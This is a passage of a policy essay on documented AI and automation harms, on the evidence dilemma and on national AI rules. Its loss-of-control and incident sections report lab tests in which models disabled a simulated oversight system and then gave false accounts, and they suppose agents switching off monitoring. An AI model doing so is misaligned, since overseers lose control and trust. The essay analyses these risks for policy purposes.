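The base rates are questionable because they count arrests rather than crimes. If police watch one neighborhood more closely, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behavior. A tool could then predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overestimate how much crime one of them commits.

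Researchers used ProPublica's COMPAS data for years before anyone noticed a serious mistake in it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not been arrested again. This left in 998 people who should have been dropped and raised the apparent rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people who were not arrested again, so ProPublica's main finding still held. Barenstein could check it because ProPublica had published the data.

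The investigation influenced the law within weeks. Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to driving a stolen car and evading police, challenged his six-year sentence after the trial judge cited his high COMPAS scores. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the scores, but not as the deciding factor, and required written warnings about the tool's limits and the studies that raised questions about race. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that the law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted judges could follow these instructions.

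COMPAS is a difficult case for both sides of the debate about international institutions. The facts were public by 2016, which supports the sufficiency argument, but they did not settle which kind of fairness legislators should require. An international panel could have explained the mathematics, but legislators would still have had to make that choice. They also have to decide how a score will be used, because a false positive does much less damage if a high score gets someone drug treatment than if it keeps them in jail.

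### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Official inquiries can uncover more than researchers or journalists because they can demand documents and question the people responsible. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as if they had cheated on childcare benefits. Some had made only a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, but had to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their savings and homes.

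From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications officials should check. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's indicators included whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed the highest-risk applications received no explanation of why the model had selected them.

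A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The government promised each victim at least €30,000. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Under the EU's AI Act, systems that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits are now classed as high-risk.

The algorithm caused only part of this harm. It helped decide whom officials investigated, but the demand for full repayment came from a harsh reading of the benefits law, which the country's highest administrative court accepted until 2019. Even with a perfectly fair model, some parents would still have faced that demand. Better AI rules and a more forgiving benefits law would each have helped.

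### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to look for people who had received too much in welfare payments. The program, which used no machine learning, took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

This goes wrong for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student claims benefits for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then finds a job and earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The program would calculate that she had A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits, and she would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

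The government claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people in this way. In November 2019 it conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it later refunded the money. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard evidence from families who had lost relatives to suicide, and found that officials had received legal advice against the scheme before it began. It recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

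Robodebt is evidence about automation, although supporters of the sufficiency argument often cite it as an AI scandal. A law that applied only to machine learning would not have covered it. The scheme was also illegal from the start, so Australia's problem was that nobody enforced the law for four years.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of the famous studies predate ChatGPT. More recent evidence covers a wider range of harms, but much of it comes from lawsuits and complaints, which are harder to interpret than controlled tests.

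In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. She alleged that its automated lending model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly by using the average default rate at the applicant's college. As with the health-care algorithm, a variable that did not mention race could still act as a proxy for it. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed a large group of people to jointly pursue a claim that Workday's hiring software discriminates against applicants over 40. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

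The evidence on sexual deepfakes is stronger because the image itself is the harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Better searching could explain some of that increase, but hardly all of it. Around the new year, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 Grok images that the chatbot had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not establish how many of the sexualized images showed real people who had not consented.

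X restricted the feature in January 2026, and British and EU regulators opened investigations. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 had already made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The act also gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a request.

Individual cases of AI-enabled fraud are easy to document. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. In May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were imitating senior US officials with AI-generated voice messages. The amount of fraud AI has added is much harder to measure, because victims often cannot tell whether a caller's voice was real, and some of these criminals would have succeeded without AI.

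The evidence about chatbots and minors is the most disturbing and the least settled. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Megan Garcia had already brought a similar case against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. A judge allowed most of her case to proceed in May 2025, but the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death. Transcripts can show what a chatbot wrote to a child, but it is much harder to know what would have happened without the chatbot.

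Companies and legislators acted before research had settled whether chatbots harm users. OpenAI introduced parental controls, and Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Acting early seems reasonable because the precautions impose little burden and the possible harm is a child's death.

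### Why incident counts are not rates

Several organizations keep public databases of reported AI harm, which are useful for finding out what can go wrong but are a poor guide to how often it does. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists Optum's algorithm as one incident with seven reports, although the algorithm affected a very large number of patients. A single chatbot conversation that reached the newspapers could also count as one incident.

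We cannot calculate how often face recognition leads to wrongful arrest, because there is no reliable national total of arrests made using it. The nine wrongful arrests would be a much higher rate out of a thousand such arrests than out of a million. Growth in the number of reported incidents can also mislead. If reports double in a year while use of AI quadruples, each use has become half as likely to lead to a report, although more people have been hurt.

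The number of recorded AI incidents also depends on which harms people notice and report. Someone who loses a job to a biased screening program usually never finds out, and journalists write more about AI when the public is interested in it. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that incident trackers "undoubtedly just scratch the surface" and that the companies with the best data on AI's effects publish almost none of it.

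OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people a week. No incident database could have produced this rate, but it doesn't show how many of these users the chatbot made worse. To find that out, researchers would need to follow users over time, with access that only the company could give them.

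### From a documented harm to a rule

The first premise of the sufficiency argument is true. Specific uses of AI and automation have harmed individuals, and in the best-studied cases investigators know how. But legislators still have to choose a rule, and the evidence of harm often supports more than one. After Porcha Woodruff's arrest, a state could set an accuracy standard for face recognition, forbid arrests based on a match alone, or ban police from using it. Forbidding arrests based on a match alone would probably have prevented hers, and that rule would still work as the software changes. An accuracy standard might not have prevented it, since even a very accurate program makes some mistakes when it searches millions of faces.

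Hanna and Bender treat talk of human extinction as a distraction from real harm, but past harms cannot show what more capable systems will do.

An international panel would have added little to what investigators have documented about harm from AI. ProPublica relied on Florida's open-records law, Obermeyer and colleagues used one hospital's files, and the Dutch and Australian investigators used their legal powers over their own governments. A panel that only summarized published research would have had to wait for their findings. A country that wants more evidence of this kind can start by giving its own investigators better access.

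## Where the evidence is unsettled, and whether rules should wait for it

Investigators could document Robodebt and the wrongful arrests because the harm had already happened. Legislators who regulate frontier AI are often trying to prevent something that has not happened yet, or that researchers have seen only in a laboratory. They face what researchers call the evidence dilemma, because they may pass a bad rule if they act on weak evidence and may be too late if they wait for better evidence.

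Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) puts more weight on the danger of waiting in its July report, warning that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make the decisions that depended on it. Neither group recommends particular rules.

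Studies take time, and the Panel also found that AI is becoming harder to test. Companies choose most of the test results that governments see. A model may have memorized the answers to a published test, and some models can recognize when they are being tested. More capable models may be better at recognizing tests, so waiting will not necessarily bring clearer evidence.

There is also little evidence on whether the rules work. The Panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary company commitments, and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. If a government waits for proof that a rule works, another government has to try the rule first.

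UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew a firmer conclusion than the Panel did. At the report's launch he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), which suggests that he doesn't want countries to hold back their rules until the Panel has finished its work. He was not endorsing the national-first view, since he also urged leaders to "act together, and without delay", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

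The two groups agree on much, but they are not independent. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, two other Panel members were senior advisers to his report, and the Panel cites that report when describing the evidence dilemma.

### Biological misuse

Both groups think AI is making it easier to get the knowledge needed for biological weapons, but neither can say how much this adds to the danger. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

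Some experts think most novices would still fail to get the equipment and regulated materials or carry out the procedures. Researchers also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes people with existing expertise more efficient. The Panel listed this whole subject among those it could not yet draw confident conclusions about.

The most direct experiment would test whether AI helps people make a weapon, but running it could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers instead use harmless substitute tasks and have to guess how well the results carry over. Some relevant data is also classified.

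Other facts are easier to establish. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialized biological AI tools, which found that only 3 percent had any safeguards. A legislator can ask why the figure is so low before knowing how likely an attack is.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks is much stronger. By early 2026 criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI in their operations, and an AI agent had found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in the software used for one competition. By July the Panel could report that new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, had found many unknown flaws in widely used software within a few weeks, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

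Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. The Firefox figures are good news for defenders because Mozilla used AI to find flaws and then fixed them, but an attacker with the same model could have used those flaws to break in. The models' developers gave selected organizations early access, which helps those organizations but leaves others without the same protection.

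The balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on who can use the best models and how quickly people fix their software. Governments can influence both, so it makes little sense for them to wait for researchers to find out which side will win.

### Jobs

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The Panel reported that in the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to others. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

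The Panel took this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only a narrow group of young workers, so both findings could be true even if the countries' institutions made no difference. Some companies also blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, so layoff announcements are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs.

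Forecasts differ even more. One cautious estimate is that AI will raise productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. More data on today's labor market will not fully settle this disagreement, because the forecasts differ mostly on how the economy would respond to AI systems that do not exist yet. Better employment statistics would still help governments notice a change early. The Panel recommends updating national statistics and getting more data from AI developers.

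### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would require an AI system to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

Their February report found that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ways. In laboratory tests, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. The tests show that these models were capable of such behavior, though critics can fairly object that the instruction invited it.

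Some experts think more capable systems could plausibly cause human extinction, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The Panel did not try to settle this disagreement in July, but it found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations was growing.

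### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Someone who thinks rules on biological risk should wait could point to a large trial that found no significant benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

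Three of the tasks made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

However, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They later calculated that, because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

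Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of its members completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

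AI helped much more with work on a computer than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The laboratory participants rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The trial is weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Its participants worked mostly with models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available to them only in August. The models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a better model might not make such mistakes. People are also getting more practice at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

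In another way, the trial was too easy. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to do all of this, probably in secret.

A larger trial with newer models could show whether those models help beginners with these tasks. But the first trial took almost eight months from its first session to publication, and a repeat would probably also be published after companies had replaced the models it tested. No trial of this kind can show how many people would try to make a weapon, or how much risk of a pandemic a government should accept.

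### One incident, two explanations

Even with more facts, people can still disagree about what went wrong. In September 2026 the UN Scientific Panel published a brief about the incident that had alarmed Amodei, which involved OpenAI's agents. According to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel concluded that people cannot count on today's safeguards to keep more capable AI agents under control, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

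Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel turned a company's failure into a technical mystery. In their view, the system did what its developer had set it up to do, and the remedy is to hold the developer liable. They also object that the Panel interpreted the agents' written reasoning as if it came from a humanlike mind. They write that liability for corporate misbehavior is enough reason to act and does not depend on contested claims about catastrophe.

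They are right that a government can penalize carelessness without settling whether AI might escape human control. But their explanation does not rule out the Panel's. A company can be careless with a system that also pursues goals nobody intended, and improving one company's security would not give other developers a way to train such goals away. The Panel did consider liability, but noted that courts would struggle to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one company to pay.

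Researchers could investigate how often agents behave this way and whether particular training methods make it more likely, but they cannot decide how to divide responsibility among a developer's engineers, its managers and the regulators who allowed the work. A legislator can require companies to report such incidents without choosing between the two explanations, since the reports would be useful under either one.

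### The dispute over evidence-based policy

People disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI, and about who should have to provide it. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In an essay that year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued more precisely that if a policy is "highly committal", the evidence for the risk should meet a high standard.

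This seems right for a ban or a strict license, which can be expensive and hard to undo. Bommasani and his co-authors also wanted more research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do without it. Hong and colleagues' comparison with an internet-only group is an example. Bommasani and 19 co-authors returned to the subject in a 2025 *Science* article, which *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites.

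Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there is no past data to check them against. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of houses, but nobody has a comparable record of advanced AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

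Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report explaining why. Some effects are also much harder to measure than others, and a long run without accidents can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

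Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. They criticize the 2024 essay because five of its 17 authors did not disclose their ties to companies that AI rules might affect. The essay's website later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. As with the company leaders behind IPAIS, these ties do not make the essay's argument wrong.

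The historical comparison also relies on a biased sample, since tobacco and fossil fuels are famous cases because their dangers turned out to be real. A fair test would include cases in which people demanded urgent action on a danger that turned out to be small or imaginary. Without such cases, the history shows that industries can misuse a demand for evidence, but not how often the demand is mistaken.

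People may keep demanding evidence after it has been published. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford, as saying there "hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". Researchers had already published studies of discrimination in face analysis and in a health-care algorithm by then. A standard of evidence is useful only if its supporters say in advance what would meet it.

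The two sides are closer than they may appear. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were in the writing group for Bengio's 2026 report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so they worked on the same summary of the facts despite disagreeing about what governments should do. Casper and colleagues also accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone some rules.

### Rules that produce evidence

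Casper and colleagues argue that scientific uncertainty can justify delaying substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with an AI system, for example by forbidding them to release it. Process rules set procedures developers must follow, such as registering the system or recording its tests.

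"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for rules that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including national institutes to study AI, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. The paper compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that only the EU had enacted a requirement to report incidents. Some American states have since passed their own reporting laws.

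An incident-reporting law has to define a serious incident, set a deadline and name an agency to receive the reports. The agency can notice patterns that no single company could see. Suppose three developers each find one case of an AI agent switching off its monitoring software. Each might treat it as an odd fault and fix it quietly. A regulator with all three reports could ask whether the developers had used similar training methods, and warn other companies.

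A legal duty also changes what companies write down. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about recording dangers, because a plaintiff could use the documents against them. Under a voluntary system, a company that investigates a problem thoroughly may be worse off in court than one that never looked. If every developer has to keep records that regulators and courts can inspect, companies are no longer safer if they don't investigate.

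The UN Scientific Panel called the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggested measures including incident reporting and monitoring of AI systems after release. Reporting will be least complete for open models, because developers cannot monitor how people use them.

Companies may object that information from process rules will lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That is a good answer, but they take the burden of compliance a little too lightly. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but a small company might struggle with an independent risk assessment, which requires skilled staff and access to trade secrets.

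Process rules also do little to stop harm while the evidence comes in. Incident reporting is a poor defense against a pathogen, because the first serious incident could itself be the disaster. For a risk like this, governments would need tests before release, reports of near misses, and perhaps a substantive rule.

### When waiting costs more than acting

An illustrative calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a substantive rule would impose a burden of 1 unit a year and, if the harm is real, prevent 10 units of harm a year. The probability that the harm is real is 0.2, and an assessment will settle the question in two years.

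If the government waits, it pays nothing for the rule but may suffer two years of harm. The expected cost is 0.2 × 10 × 2 = 4.

If the government acts now, the rule costs 1 × 2 = 2 during the assessment. There is also a probability of 0.8 that the harm turns out not to be real. The government may then be stuck with a mistaken rule for a while, because repeal is slow or because some companies have come to benefit from the rule. If L is the cost of being stuck, the expected cost of acting is 2 + 0.8L.

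Acting costs less than waiting when 2 + 0.8L is less than 4, so L, the cost of being stuck with the rule, must be below 2.5. If that cost is only the rule's running cost of 1 a year, the government has two and a half years after the assessment to repeal the rule.

This result rests on several assumptions:

- The harm is either 10 a year or nothing, it starts immediately, and the rule prevents all of it.
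- The assessment is free and always correct, and it takes two years whether or not the rule is in force.
- If the harm is real, the rule is in force from the end of the second year in either case, so later costs are the same.
- The government cares only about the expected cost, and costs in later years count as much as costs now.

The probability matters a great deal:

| Probability that the harm is real | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of the rule for two years | Acting is cheaper if L is below |
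|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 0 (never) |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

The rule's effectiveness matters just as much. If it prevented only half of the harm, the government acting at a probability of 0.2 would still expect to suffer 2 in harm during the assessment. Even if it could repeal the rule for free, it would at best break even. Bengio and colleagues warn about this danger of ineffective early rules.

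A legislator does not need an exact probability. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably object that nobody knows where the 0.2 comes from, but if repeal is easy, she only has to judge whether the probability is above or below about 0.1. If she cannot judge even that, the calculation will not help her, and she has a stronger reason to start with rules that produce evidence.

Suppose a reporting rule costs 0.2 a year and cuts the assessment from two years to one. The government then expects to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 in harm and 0.2 on reports, a total of 2.2 instead of 4. Because the evidence arrives sooner, it is less urgent to adopt the substantive rule before the assessment is finished, and adding it during that year is worthwhile only if L is below 1.25.

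The calculation is least useful for irreversible harm. It gives a small chance of a pandemic the same weight as a certain but much smaller loss, though many people would pay extra to avoid the pandemic. It also depends on an assessment eventually giving a clear answer, which may never happen for loss of control over AI. For both risks, this favors early rules that are inexpensive and easy to revise, such as required tests before release. Job losses, by contrast, would probably appear over months or years, and governments could compensate some of the people affected. A law restricting automation could be costly and hard to repeal, so a government could reasonably collect better employment data before passing one.

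## Which risks a country can reduce by acting alone

A country that regulates AI bears the whole burden of its rules but may get only part of the benefit, and the argument for international coordination is about this difference. If biased hiring software harms only people within the country, the country gets all of the benefit of regulating it. If people anywhere can misuse its companies' models, rules for those companies also protect foreigners, and models from abroad can still harm its own citizens.

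### Two countries and one rule

Suppose two identical countries each have an AI industry. Each could adopt a rule that costs 3 a year and prevents all the harm its own industry does.

If unregulated AI does 4 units of harm at home and none abroad, a country bears a burden of 3 if it regulates and 4 if it doesn't. Each country is therefore better off regulating, whatever the other does.

Now suppose the AI causes 2 units of harm at home and 2 abroad. The total is still 4, but a country that regulates gives up 3 units to spare itself only 2.

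| | Country B regulates | Country B does not regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Country A regulates | A bears 3, B bears 3 | A bears 5, B bears 2 |
| Country A does not regulate | A bears 2, B bears 5 | A bears 4, B bears 4 |

If country B regulates, country A bears a burden of 3 with the rule and 2 without it. If B does not regulate, A bears 5 with the rule and 4 without it. A therefore does better without the rule whatever B does, and the same is true for B. As a result, neither regulates and each bears 4, when each would have borne 3 if both had regulated.

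More generally, call the harm at home h, the harm abroad a, and the cost of the rule c. A country gains by regulating alone when h is greater than c. The two countries gain by regulating together when h + a is greater than c. They need to cooperate only when the rule costs more than the harm at home but less than the total harm. A country can gain by adopting an inexpensive rule alone even if half the harm falls abroad. If the rule cost 1 instead of 3, each country would adopt it alone, because it would spend 1 to prevent 2 in harm at home.

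### What the example leaves out

Countries deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two countries regulate, and each will drop its rule if the other does. A country that drops its rule bears 2 instead of 3 this year, but 4 instead of 3 in every later year. It should keep the rule unless it cares very little about the future. But the threat works only if each country can see whether the other is still complying.

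Countries also differ in power, and many have no frontier developers. If only country A has an AI industry, and that industry does harm of 2 to each country when unregulated, country B suffers the harm but has no industry of its own to regulate. Regulating would cost A 3 and spare it harm of 2, leaving it worse off by 1, so both countries would gain if B paid A between 1 and 2 to regulate. If B were powerful, it might use threats instead.

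Finally, a country can make foreign companies follow its rules if they want to sell there. If country A's rule also kept out all the harm from country B's industry, A would bear 3 as the lone regulator instead of 5. A bears 4 when neither country regulates, so it would have a reason to go first. This only helps with harm that arrives through products on sale, and doesn't stop hackers, who can attack without selling anything in the country.

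### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

The Act bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet to build face recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, followed on December 2, 2026, less than a year after the Grok scandal.

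The EU's AI Act still allows systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or score exams, but their suppliers will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Since August 2026, companies have had to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, unless that is obvious.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The law firm WSGR explains that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and access to models, order corrections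 and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow on August 2, 2028. The main reason was a lack of technical standards for how companies should comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated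 October 2026). The delay covers systems that decide who gets public benefits, so the duties written for cases like the Dutch childcare scandal will start seven years after the parliamentary inquiry into it.

The AI Office may also be too small. It has 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 who work on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post (Gao [高], 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

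These delays show that national rules can be slow. An international regulator might not have prevented them, since it would also have needed standards and staff.

### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, assess those risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*). It also protects whistleblowers and lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). California acted without waiting even for national rules, and Newsom said the state had a role "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s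 SB 53*).

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares these laws with each other and with the EU's rules.

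Congress may override all three states' laws. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The draft's own requirements for frontier models closely follow those of the three states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrows its ban on state laws.

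### China's binding rules

China started earlier, with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 and rules on deepfakes that took effect in January 2023. Binding rules on generative AI followed in August 2023, two months before the IPAIS proposal. Companies whose public chatbots could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

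Some duties in China's AI rules protect the government more than the user. The generative AI rules, for example, require content to reflect "core socialist values", which no international body could have agreed on. They also exempt research and products that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so they do little to limit the development of more capable models.

The EU, California, New York, Illinois and China all adopted AI rules without a global AI regulator, and none exists today.

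### Why modest rules passed

In the two-country example, neither country regulates AI that does half its harm abroad. Yet the American state laws cover cyberattacks and biological weapons, which could hurt people anywhere. One explanation is that publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents costs a large AI company little, so the benefit to a state's own residents is enough to justify the law.

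The history of the state bills fits this explanation. CSIS found that the strictest bills failed, while those closer to what companies already did became law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement. Lobbying could also explain this pattern, since companies fight hardest against the rules that cost them most.

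Governments have been much more cautious about rules that would slow development. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written before the EU formally adopted its Act, observed that no major jurisdiction had banned the development of general AI, either because the threat did not seem immediate or because a ban might push the research elsewhere. It considered light regulation a rational choice for small countries, which mostly have to accept rules made by others. The laws passed since then still do not forbid companies to train more capable models.

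### Evidence for and against a Brussels Effect

A Brussels Effect would give people outside Europe some protection without a treaty.

There is some evidence that companies are responding to the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the voluntary code of practice that the EU offers as a way to comply. Soares reports that X signed only the chapter on safety and security and that Meta did not sign. All of these large signatories except Mistral are American, so the EU can influence companies based outside it.

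But signing the code only shows that a company intends to comply in Europe. Whether people elsewhere benefit depends on what the rule requires. The results of testing a model for dangerous capabilities apply wherever the model is used, and it would be odd for a company to fix a serious flaw only for Europeans. But it could easily limit a notice that users are talking to a chatbot to Europe. The EU's influence should therefore be stronger on testing and security than on labels.

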